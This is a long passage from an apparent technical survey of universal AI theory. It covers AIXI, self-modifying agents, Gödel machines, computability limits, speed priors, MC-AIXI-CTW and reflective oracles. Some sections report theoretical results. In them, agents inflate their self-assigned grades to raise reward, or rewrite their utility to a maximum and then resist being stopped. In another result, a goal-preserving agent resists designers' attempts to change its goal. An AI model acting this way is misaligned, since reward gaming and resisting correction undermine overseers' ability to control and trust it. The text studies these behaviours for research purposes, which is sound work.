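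Africa and Ting also trained two small language models using the models' own grades as rewards. On a summarization task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. When the model's grades affected its reward, they exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 on average. Decoupling the grades from the reward, while the model still graded itself, reduced this average gap to about 0.55, so the model remained overconfident.

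*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a reward for which the optimal policy still does the task. The agent has three needs, each starting at 0.5, and its "drive" is the sum of their squares, which starts at 0.75. The agent earns reward when the drive falls and loses reward when it rises. These gains and losses cancel over time, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 in total from its needs, even if it can reset them to zero by pressing a button.

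The agent also earns a reward for its main task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some solution earned more than 0.75 in total, so an optimal policy that sees the whole layout solves the task. That policy presses the button once or twice along the way.

A standard learning algorithm nevertheless solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Its policies stayed close to random, so it had failed to learn the task rather than found a successful strategy for maximizing reward. An optimal agent does succeed at this task, unlike in the delusion box. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for each press was enough for the learner to solve the task in every run.

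## Letting the agent rewrite its own code and goals

A delusion box changes only an agent's percepts, but an agent that can reach its own hardware might also edit its program, including the part that specifies its goal. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems will tend to protect that part unless their designers counteract the tendency. A system that changes its goal will pursue the new goal in every later decision, which is usually bad for the old one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers because it would then play less chess.

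In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on his paper, Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by rewarding the time when that copy reads zero. Storing a large utility function might take more resources than its unused parts justify. And an agent might gain by openly adopting a preference for retaliation, because the threat would deter attackers.

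The argument assumes that the system maximizes expected utility. Omohundro supported this assumption with a theorem showing that others can exploit any agent that does not. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that being exploitable does not by itself drive an AI to become rational, and that real agents can only approximate rationality. The formal work on universal agents assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, so it avoids the first objection but not the second.

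### The formal model

Orseau and Ring brought self-modification into the AIXI framework in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). Their agents can rewrite their own code, which the environment can read but not change. In Ring and Orseau's paper on delusion boxes, the environment can change the code too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar model to prove a formal version of Omohundro's argument.

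In their model, every action has two parts. The world action $\check a_t$ affects the environment as usual, and the second part names the policy that will choose the next action:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1}).$$

The agent leaves itself unchanged by naming its current policy as its next one. In a second version of the model, the agent instead uses its action to choose its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, and its next policy is optimal for that function. A utility function assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where that number is the latest reward.

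Learning does not count as self-modification here. Q-learning updates its estimates, but one fixed rule from histories to actions describes all of its behavior.

The agent can make any modification that has a name, at any time. A real agent could do less, but if an agent with these powers would not misuse them, a weaker one would not either.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions. They differ in which utility function judges the future and in which policy the agent expects to choose its later actions:

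$$Q^{\mathrm{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{plan}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})\Bigr]$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{plan}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_{1:k})\Bigr]$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{real}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_{1:k})\Bigr]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{plan}}$ is calculated as if the current policy will choose every later action, even after the agent modifies itself. In $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{real}}$, each new policy takes over once the agent installs it. A **hedonistic** agent (he) evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An **ignorant** agent (ig) evaluates the future with its current utility function but doesn't account for how a rewrite will change its behaviour. A **realistic** agent (re) also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how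 a rewrite will change its behaviour.

Suppose a machine gets utility 0.8 for each step spent sorting mail and 0 for each idle step. The discount factor is 0.9, and values in this section are plain discounted sums, so the highest possible value is 10. At the first step, the machine sorts mail and chooses one of three options for its code. If it sets its utility to 1 everywhere, all later actions tie, and it happens to break the tie by idling.

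| Choice at the first step | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Set utility to 1 everywhere | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Install a policy that always idles | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |

The realistic values also match what the machine would actually achieve, judged by its original goal. The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, which Everitt and colleagues proved is always an optimal choice for it. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that sets its utility to 1. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive and keep that utility, which could make it hard to stop.

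The ignorant agent has no reason to prefer any of the three choices, so it may wreck itself by accident. Agents that use a dualistic model, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense because the model cannot represent an action that changes the agent.

### Goal preservation as a theorem

Suppose the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function. For every percept sequence, let $h_{<t}$ be the history that results when the agent acts and rewrites itself as its successive policies dictate. Everitt and colleagues proved that

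$$Q^{\mathrm{re}}_1\bigl(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})\bigr) \;=\; Q^{\mathrm{re}}_1\bigl(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t})\bigr).$$

No matter how many times the agent has rewritten itself by step $t$, its next action is as good as the one its original policy would have chosen, as judged by its original utility function.

The proof is an induction:

1. The first action is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose the action at step $t$ is optimal but installs a policy that acts suboptimally after some possible percept.
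3. Keeping the original policy would do better after that percept and at least as well after all the others. Since every percept has positive probability, keeping it has a strictly higher expected value.
4. The action at step $t$ was therefore not optimal, which is a contradiction.

The agent may still make harmless changes. If the sorting machine could install different code that behaved identically, both options would be worth 8. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, where it might also block useful changes. Hibbard earlier proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but this also holds for the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

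The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent optimizes perfectly.
- It knows exactly what each modification will do to it.
- Neither its utility nor its beliefs about percepts depend on which modifications it has made.
- Only the agent changes its code. Nobody else does, and neither does the environment.
- It discounts geometrically. A time-inconsistent agent could have a reason to rewrite its later selves.

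The guarantee covers only the histories the agent produces, so a later policy may prescribe bad actions in situations the agent will never reach. The guarantee also does not stop the chess program from altering the board display, because doing so changes its percepts, not its utility function.

Goal preservation can be a problem. If the designers wanted the sorting machine to pack boxes instead, it would value the change at 0.8 and keeping its present goal at 8, so it would resist. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent designed to learn its utility function gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning.

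Exploration is vulnerable for a similar reason. Thompson sampling sometimes gives up expected value, so a realistic agent that could edit its own exploration rule might delete it and lose asymptotic optimality.

### Imperfect optimizers

Step 3 of the proof requires the agent to reject every loss, however small. Suppose the sorting machine considers rewriting itself to follow a policy identical to its own, except that it stops sorting forever if the first percept is a rare one with probability 0.001. Stopping would lose all later utility, which is 7.2, but the expected loss is only 0.0072. A perfect optimizer refuses the rewrite, but an agent that accepts any option within 0.01 of the best may make it.

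In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied what happens when such errors accumulate, comparing four kinds of imperfect agent in Everitt and colleagues' model. The table gives the paper's bounds on the loss in future value for a correct discount factor of 0.9, with errors of 0.01 in the first three rows.

| Agent | Its error | Bound on the loss | Does the bound grow? |
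|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | Accepts options slightly worse than the best | $0.01/0.9^{\,t-1}$, up to 10 | Yes, exponentially |
| ε-misaligned | Has a slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | No |
| ε-ignorant | Has slightly wrong probabilities for the next percept | 1.65 | No |
| ε-impatient | Uses a discount factor of 0.8 | 4.4 | No |

The last three agents act optimally on mistaken knowledge. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that they preserve their mistakes, which can be harmful but do not get worse.

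For the ε-optimizer, discounting causes the growth. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step. The agent tolerates a loss of $\varepsilon$ there, so it may accept any $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The general bound is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where the second term is the most that any agent can lose.

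Tětek and colleagues gave an example that comes within a factor of $\gamma$ of this bound. A good action always earns 1 and a bad action 0, and each policy installs the next in a sequence. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the policies act well for 66 steps and badly forever after, so the agent earns nothing from step 67 onward. Measured from the first step, this lowers the total discounted reward by less than 0.01.

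No realistic precision would prevent this over a long period. To guarantee a loss below 1 at step 1,000, $\varepsilon$ would have to be less than about $2\times10^{-46}$. The decline is slower for a more patient agent: with a discount factor of 0.99 and the original $\varepsilon$, the bound takes about 900 steps to reach its maximum.

An agent that cannot modify itself could also follow a fixed policy that acts well for 66 steps and badly afterward, and it would look just as good at the start. Tětek and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an ordinary ε-optimizer stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best option in every situation, because it makes a fresh, nearly optimal choice each time. Self-modification is dangerous in their model because one tolerable choice can remove the procedure that would have made the later choices.

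The analysis covers the worst case, and most imperfect agents might do much better. The model also leaves out human operators who could correct the agent. A collapse at step 67 would hardly matter to designers who valued the future as little as the discount factor implies, but it matters to designers who chose that factor to make planning easier and still care about the long run.

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers the original theorem with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the equality then holds only with probability 1, whereas Everitt and colleagues stated it for every percept sequence. The two statements differ only if some percept has probability zero, which both papers' definitions exclude.

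Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied agents that learn from independent samples and can change their own learning machinery. They proved that the standard guarantee of learning from a finite sample survives if and only if a fixed limit applies to the capacity of every model the agent could adopt, where capacity means the variety of patterns a model can fit. Without such a limit, an agent can make a learnable task unlearnable through changes that are each rational by its own utility function.

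### The Gödel machine

A perfect optimizer that computes instantly has nothing to gain from rewriting itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that starts with imperfect code and whose computations take time. It may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The initial code contains an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. It also stores axioms describing the hardware, the code itself, the costs of computation, the environment's possible behaviour and the utility function. The searcher generates candidate programs together with attempted proofs. It is looking for a proof of a "target theorem":

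$$u(\text{switch to the candidate now}) \;>\; u(\text{keep running the present code}).$$

When it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. A candidate rewrite would take 100 steps to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and would then earn 2 per step. Switching is worth 900 × 2 = 1,800, more than the 1,000 from never changing. But if the present code would find a better candidate after 50 more steps, which also takes 100 steps to install but then earns 3 per step, continuing is worth 50 + 850 × 3 = 2,600. The target theorem is then false, so the machine should wait.

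Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem relies on the fact that keeping the present code leaves open all the rewrites the machine might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that switching is better than waiting for an alternative. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but this is not enough for safety, because consistent axioms can still be wrong about the environment. If an axiom wrongly implied that pulling a fatal lever was profitable, the machine could prove that it should install a program that pulls the lever.

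The machine also ignores any improvement it cannot prove useful, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it will never prove a target theorem. The guarantee therefore does not imply that the machine will become optimal or even improve.

### Limits on self-trust

A Gödel machine may consider installing a successor that also acts only on proofs. The natural justification is that whatever the successor proves will be true. But if the successor uses the same axioms, the machine would have to prove that its own proof system is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent system. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

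Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply this "Löbian obstacle" to Gödel machines. The machine cannot justify a successor with the same axioms on the general ground that proofs from those axioms are reliable. It also has difficulty proving that switching is better than keeping its present code, because it cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine could "prove" anything, including a target theorem for the best possible program.

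The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, but it may apply to few rewrites. Some rewrites should be unaffected, such as the one in Schmidhuber's example where pressing a lever earns the maximum reward at every step while the current code is still running a long set-up phase. Switching to the lever is better whatever the machine might prove later, because no later program could earn more.

Simply adding an axiom of self-trust makes things worse, because the system becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show the practical danger with an agent that wants to press a button at some point but does not care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it eventually. Waiting seems safe at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Unlike the agent with a moving horizon, it procrastinates because it trusts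 its own future reasoning.

One partial solution is to give each successor weaker axioms, which the present version can prove sound. An agent that starts at level seven of this hierarchy can then rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising approach, an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next sound for a restricted class of statements, such as the claim that the agent does not destroy the world before any given time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code the agent may rewrite.

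Current self-improving systems mostly avoid the problem by running tests instead of searching for proofs, as *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their counterexample is a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. The result holds even if the test can randomize and err up to a third of the time.

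A reliable test becomes possible if it only has to compare the performance of finitely many proposals over a limited period. But the guarantee then covers only the measured score. If each update gains 1 point during the test period and loses 2 points afterward, ten updates raise the measured score by 10 and lower the true score by 10.

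## Limiting computation

AIXI's formula does not penalize computation. Hutter illustrates this with a message encrypted by RSA, a common method whose security depends on how long it takes to factor a large number. The program that factors the number and decrypts the message is short, so AIXI needs very little evidence to learn it, however long it would take to run. *From Grind to Grasp* adds that the formula leaves out the benefit of doing a computation once and reusing the result.

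An agent with limited computing power has to consider fewer hypotheses, plan only approximately, or settle for being the best among limited agents.

### How far AIXI is from computable

No program can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program ever stops. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. Ordinary programs are at level 1. A level 2 computer also has an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program stops. It still can't solve the halting problem for level 2 computers. That takes a level 3 computer with a stronger oracle, and the same pattern continues at each higher level.

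Level 2 can also be described without oracles. A function $f$ is **limit-computable** if some ordinary program, given $x$ and a running time $k$, produces answers that converge to $f(x)$ as $k$ grows. For the halting problem, such a program can simulate the program in question for $k$ steps and output "yes" if it halts in that time and "no" otherwise. The output is eventually correct, but a user who sees "no" can't tell whether it is final.

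Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a model of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because ordinary programs cannot even approximate anything higher in the hierarchy. An agent is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible. Leike and Hutter proved that the following levels are sufficient.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
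| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

Exact optimality is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than ε-optimality because actions can tie. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, the action ranked higher may keep changing forever as a program improves its estimates. An ε-optimal agent can take either action. Leike and Hutter note that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the loss in value is small.

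The original definition adds another level of incomputability because it counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then nothing forever. An agent using the original definition takes the 0.01. To evaluate an action, it has to establish that the environment will never end, which is a claim about infinitely many steps. The revised definition counts every reward the agent expects to receive, whether or not the environment ends afterwards. This makes ε-optimal AIXI limit-computable even with an infinite horizon.

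AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. If a program computed its policy, some computable environment could run that program and reward only deviations from it, as in Lattimore and Hutter's proof about computable policies. Suppose that a single deviation earns reward 1 forever, and that this environment has prior weight $w > 0$. AIXI would follow its policy and earn nothing, so by on-policy convergence the reward it expects would eventually fall below $w$. But deviating would be worth at least $w$, because the environment fits the history perfectly. AIXI would therefore deviate, which is a contradiction.

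Leike and Hutter proved a similar result for ε-optimal agents on a specially constructed machine. The agent chooses between a reward of 1/2 at every later step and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 at every step if a certain program halts. If the program never halts, the environment eventually ends. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimum has to choose correctly, so a program that computed such a policy would solve the halting problem.

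A limit-computable agent is not necessarily usable in practice, because it has to act before anyone can tell whether its answer has settled. Stopping the approximation after any computable amount of time produces a computable policy, and no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In their paper on knowledge-seeking, Leike and Hutter used BayesExp to construct a limit-computable agent that does have this property.

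### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, limits candidate programs to $l$ bits and $t$ steps of computation per action. He first considered limiting the hypotheses in the same way and planning by exhaustive search. The resulting agent would be guaranteed to outperform only other agents that search exhaustively, and chess programs that search this way play very badly in a reasonable time.

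AIXItl searches over policies. Each candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which estimates the reward the program will earn from then on. A program could output an arbitrarily high rating, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their ratings never exceed their expected reward under the universal mixture.

1. Before its first action, AIXItl lists every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether it is a valid proof of this kind for some program. It keeps the programs that have such proofs and discards any longer than $l$ bits.
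2. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history for up to $t$ computation steps each. A program that doesn't finish in time gets a rating of 0.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.
4. It receives the next percept, adds it to the history and returns to the second step.

Suppose one program proposes the left lever with a rating of 0.4, and another proposes the right lever with a rating of 0.6. A third would correctly rate the left lever at 0.9, but the shortest proof that it never overrates itself is longer than $l_P$ bits. AIXItl therefore excludes the third program and pulls the right lever, which has the higher of the two remaining ratings.

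Hutter's theorem covers every program of at most $l$ bits that uses at most $t$ steps per action and has a validity proof within the length limit. After every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any such program.

The theorem compares the ratings that programs give themselves, not the rewards they earn. Since underrating is allowed, a program may rate itself at 0.8 now and at 0.1 on the next step. Another program with a rating of 0.2 would then take over partway through the first program's plan, and AIXItl might never earn the 0.8. Hutter acknowledges that programs must be able to continue strategies that other programs started, which is hard in, for example, the middle of a chess game. He also notes that a program may find good actions quickly but take far too long to justify them.

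Like AIXI, AIXItl depends on the choice of universal machine, because the mixture sets the upper limit on each rating. With the dogmatic prior from the lever example, no valid rating for deviating can exceed 0.09. AIXItl will obey that prior as long as some admitted program gives obedience a higher rating.

The computation per action is proportional to $2^l \cdot t$. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of 12 typed characters, and a million steps each, this is

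$$2^{100} \times 10^6 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{36}$$

steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The search for proofs takes time proportional to $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, and Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than programs. With proofs of 200 bits, the same computer would need about $2 \times 10^{39}$ years before its first action.

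### Penalizing slow programs

A prior can also take running time into account. Schmidhuber, who later designed the Gödel machine, proposed such a "speed prior" in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant with a simpler formula:

$$S_{Kt}(x) \;=\; \sum_{p\,\to\,x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the time $p$ takes to do so. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. For example, a 10-bit program that takes 1,024,000 steps has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes 1,000. In Solomonoff's prior, the shorter program would have 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Under the new prior, the total probability of all data that no program can produce within a million steps is at most one in a million.

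The prediction guarantee survives for sequences from sources whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. In the first $n$ steps, let $L$ be the expected number of errors of a predictor that knows the source. The predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ then makes at most

$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

additional errors on average, where $D_n$ grows at most in proportion to $\log n$. If $L$ is 1,000 and $D_n$ is 10, this is 220 additional errors. For Solomonoff's predictor, the corresponding quantity stays below a constant.

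Schmidhuber's prior is easier to compute but has weaker guarantees. Up to a constant factor, it replaces $2^{-\ell(p)}$ in the formula with $2^{-2\ell(p)}$. For $n$ tosses of a fair coin, the proof guarantees only that the prior gives the observed sequence a probability of at least roughly $2^{-2n}$, while the true probability is $2^{-n}$. The ratio between the two grows with every toss, so the resulting error bound is useless.

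| | $S_{Kt}$ | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on fast deterministic sequences | Proportional to $\log n$ at most | Proportional to $\log n$ at most |
| Bound for random sequences | Yes, for fast sources | Open |
| Time to compute, in general | Doubly exponential at most | Exponential at most |
| Time to compute on fast deterministic sequences | Exponential at most | Polynomial |

"Fast" here means computable in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has no comparable guarantee for random sequences.

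They also proved that no program can closely approximate either prior in polynomial time on all inputs. If one could, another fast program could run it and always output the bit to which it assigned the lower probability. The predictor would then be wrong about every bit of a fast sequence, which contradicts the theorem that it makes few errors on such sequences. The same reasoning shows that Solomonoff's prior, which succeeds on every computable sequence, cannot itself be computable.

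All these bounds concern passive prediction, so they do not show that an agent with a speed prior would explore enough to learn about the actions it avoids.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a smaller mixture in place of the universal one and replaces exhaustive planning with random sampling.

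For prediction it uses context-tree weighting, an algorithm from the 1990s. The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits just before it. A hypothesis is a tree that determines how many earlier bits matter in each context. At the end of each branch, the agent counts the zeros and ones it has seen there. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit a probability of

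$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. After one zero and three ones, this is 0.7.

There are 458,330 such trees of depth 5 or less, and the number roughly squares with each extra level. The algorithm averages over all of them exactly, and its work per bit grows only in proportion to the depth. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the recursion for doing this. At each node above the maximum depth, half the weight goes to ignoring all earlier bits and half to splitting on the next bit back. Larger trees therefore start with less weight, much as longer programs do in AIXI.

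Exhaustive planning would be too slow even with this model. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, there are about 69 billion possible futures over six steps. The agent instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates futures by drawing percepts from the model and favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or have rarely been tried. As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to those of exhaustive planning over the same number of steps.

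Both replacements weaken the guarantees. Veness and colleagues proved that the expected sum of squared prediction errors over $n$ steps is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\bigl\{-\ln w(\rho) + D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\bigr\},$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the hypotheses in the class and $D_n$ is the divergence of $\rho$ from the true environment over those steps. If the class contains the true environment, the second term can be zero and the bound stays constant. A hypothesis with weight $2^{-20}$ would give a bound of 13.9. But if the best hypothesis diverges by 0.01 per step, the bound rises to about 10,014 after a million steps, and more data need not make the agent's predictions accurate.

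One of the test tasks is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. An agent that plays at random breaks even. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, this earns 0.25 per round on average. An agent that plans only one round ahead has no reason to prefer scissors, because the benefit comes in the round after a loss.

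Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, list the original settings for this task as a tree depth of 32, a lookahead of four steps and 200 simulated futures per action. They report that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance on this task and two of the others, a simplified poker game with three cards and a 4 × 4 grid, with orders of magnitude more computation than they gave it.

### Adding hypotheses while the agent runs

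MC-AIXI-CTW and its early successors fix their hypotheses in advance, so more data cannot make up for a missing one. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a human operator add new models while the agent runs. A new model has no past predictions on which to base its weight, so their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, treats it as if it had predicted past rewards exactly as well as the agent's own mixture.

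Suppose two models started with equal weight and have assigned probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 to the rewards so far. The mixture assigned those rewards the average probability, 0.005, so a new model enters with that weight. Its share of the total weight is 0.005 / (0.009 + 0.001 + 0.005), or one third.

The agent's planning is also simpler than AIXI's. For each model, the agent calculates the value of every action as if it would follow that model's own policy afterwards, then averages the results. In the two-lever example, with two steps to plan for, this gives 1.16 for starting on the left and 1.08 for starting on the right, compared with AIXI's 1.048 and 0.992. The averages are too high because each calculation assumes that the agent will know which model is right by the second step. They also leave out the benefit of the right lever being more informative. In practice, each model is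 a mixture of many trees, and the agent can still plan to learn which tree is right.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on how far the agent's estimated value can be from that of the best available sequence of models. The sum of the squared differences is at most

$$4k H^3 r_{\max}^2 \log N,$$

where $k$ is the number of switches between models in the sequence, $H$ the planning horizon, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $N$ the number of models the agent has had. With two switches, a horizon of 4, rewards up to 1 and 20 models, the average squared difference over 100,000 steps is at most 0.015. The theorem assumes that the available models generate the history. If all of them are wrong about the world, it does not limit how much reward the agent loses.

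DynamicHedgeAIXI's hardest test was controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. At each step, the agent could vaccinate people, quarantine them or do nothing. Every 4,000 steps, the experimenters replaced the model with the lowest weight, and the new models drew on a growing share of useful features. DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than two methods based on decision trees, and it improved faster than a version of itself that gave each new model the weight of the one it replaced. On rock-paper-scissors, one of the decision-tree methods learned more steadily, although DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually reached optimal performance.

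The experimenters simulated the human operator, so the results do not show whether real experts could supply such models. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts a huge burden of learning on the expert. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts the agent to settings with other agents.

Kim and Lee's AIQI-CTW removes the planner. It uses context-tree weighting to predict the total reward over a fixed number of steps after each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Across eight runs on each of the three tasks, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. Kim and Lee had cut MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations on the grid to 40 per action to keep the running time manageable.

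AIQI, the ideal version of AIQI-CTW, has been proven to eventually come within any chosen distance of optimal. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its own future rewards. Context trees of limited depth may not include that distribution, so AIQI-CTW, like MC-AIXI-CTW, can be permanently wrong in an environment that its trees cannot represent.

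## Replacing planning with prediction of the agent's own behaviour

The rewards that AIQI predicts depend on its future actions, and those actions depend on its predictions, so it has to be able to predict itself. AIXI cannot do this. An agent with this ability may learn what it is going to do instead of planning it, and two such agents may learn to predict each other.

### The grain-of-truth problem

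Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. An environment that contains a second copy of AIXI is therefore not among the first copy's hypotheses. On-policy convergence requires the true environment to have positive weight, so it no longer applies, and neither copy is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

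Adding more hypotheses does not obviously help, because the best response to a richer class of opponent policies is usually outside that class. Kalai and Lehrer called the missing condition a "grain of truth". The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies of agents who expect their opponents' policies to come from that class.

Small solutions to the grain of truth problem are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of this game, a player always gets more reward by defecting, but both players get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set step or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A Bayesian player who expects such an opponent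 should cooperate until a defection seems likely enough, then defect forever, and this policy is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the solution because the best response may then lie outside the class.

Simulation does not solve the problem either. If program A runs program B to find out what B will do, and B runs A for the same reason, neither ever finishes.

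### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Given a program, an input and a probability $p$, the oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above $p$, and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

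A program can query whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |

Only the third row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss. A fixed answer would lead to a contradiction.

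The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the oracle that answers as if the probability of 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. Any program can find that number by repeatedly halving the range, and ten queries narrow it to within about 0.001. The oracle thus turns every semimeasure into a full probability distribution on which all programs agree.

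Ties between actions make exact optimality harder to compute for AIXI, but a reflective oracle can settle them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V^*(\text{left}) - V^*(\text{right}) + 1\bigr)$$

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If left is worth 0.6 and right 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal.

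With access to the oracle, a program can therefore follow an optimal policy in any environment that such programs can compute. The mixture of all these environments is also one of them, so the Bayes-optimal agent for the mixture, called reflective AIXI, is computable with the oracle too. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include environments that contain copies of it, which solves the grain-of-truth problem.

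### Approximating the oracle

The original proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues gave a search procedure that an ordinary computer could run:

1. List all possible queries in a fixed order.
2. At stage $k$, consider tables that give each of the first $k$ queries a probability of "yes" in multiples of $2^{-k}$. At stage 3, each of the three queries has nine possible values, so there are 729 tables.
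3. Run the programs in those queries for $k$ steps, using the table whenever they consult the oracle. Discard the table if any of its answers already contradicts what a program does.
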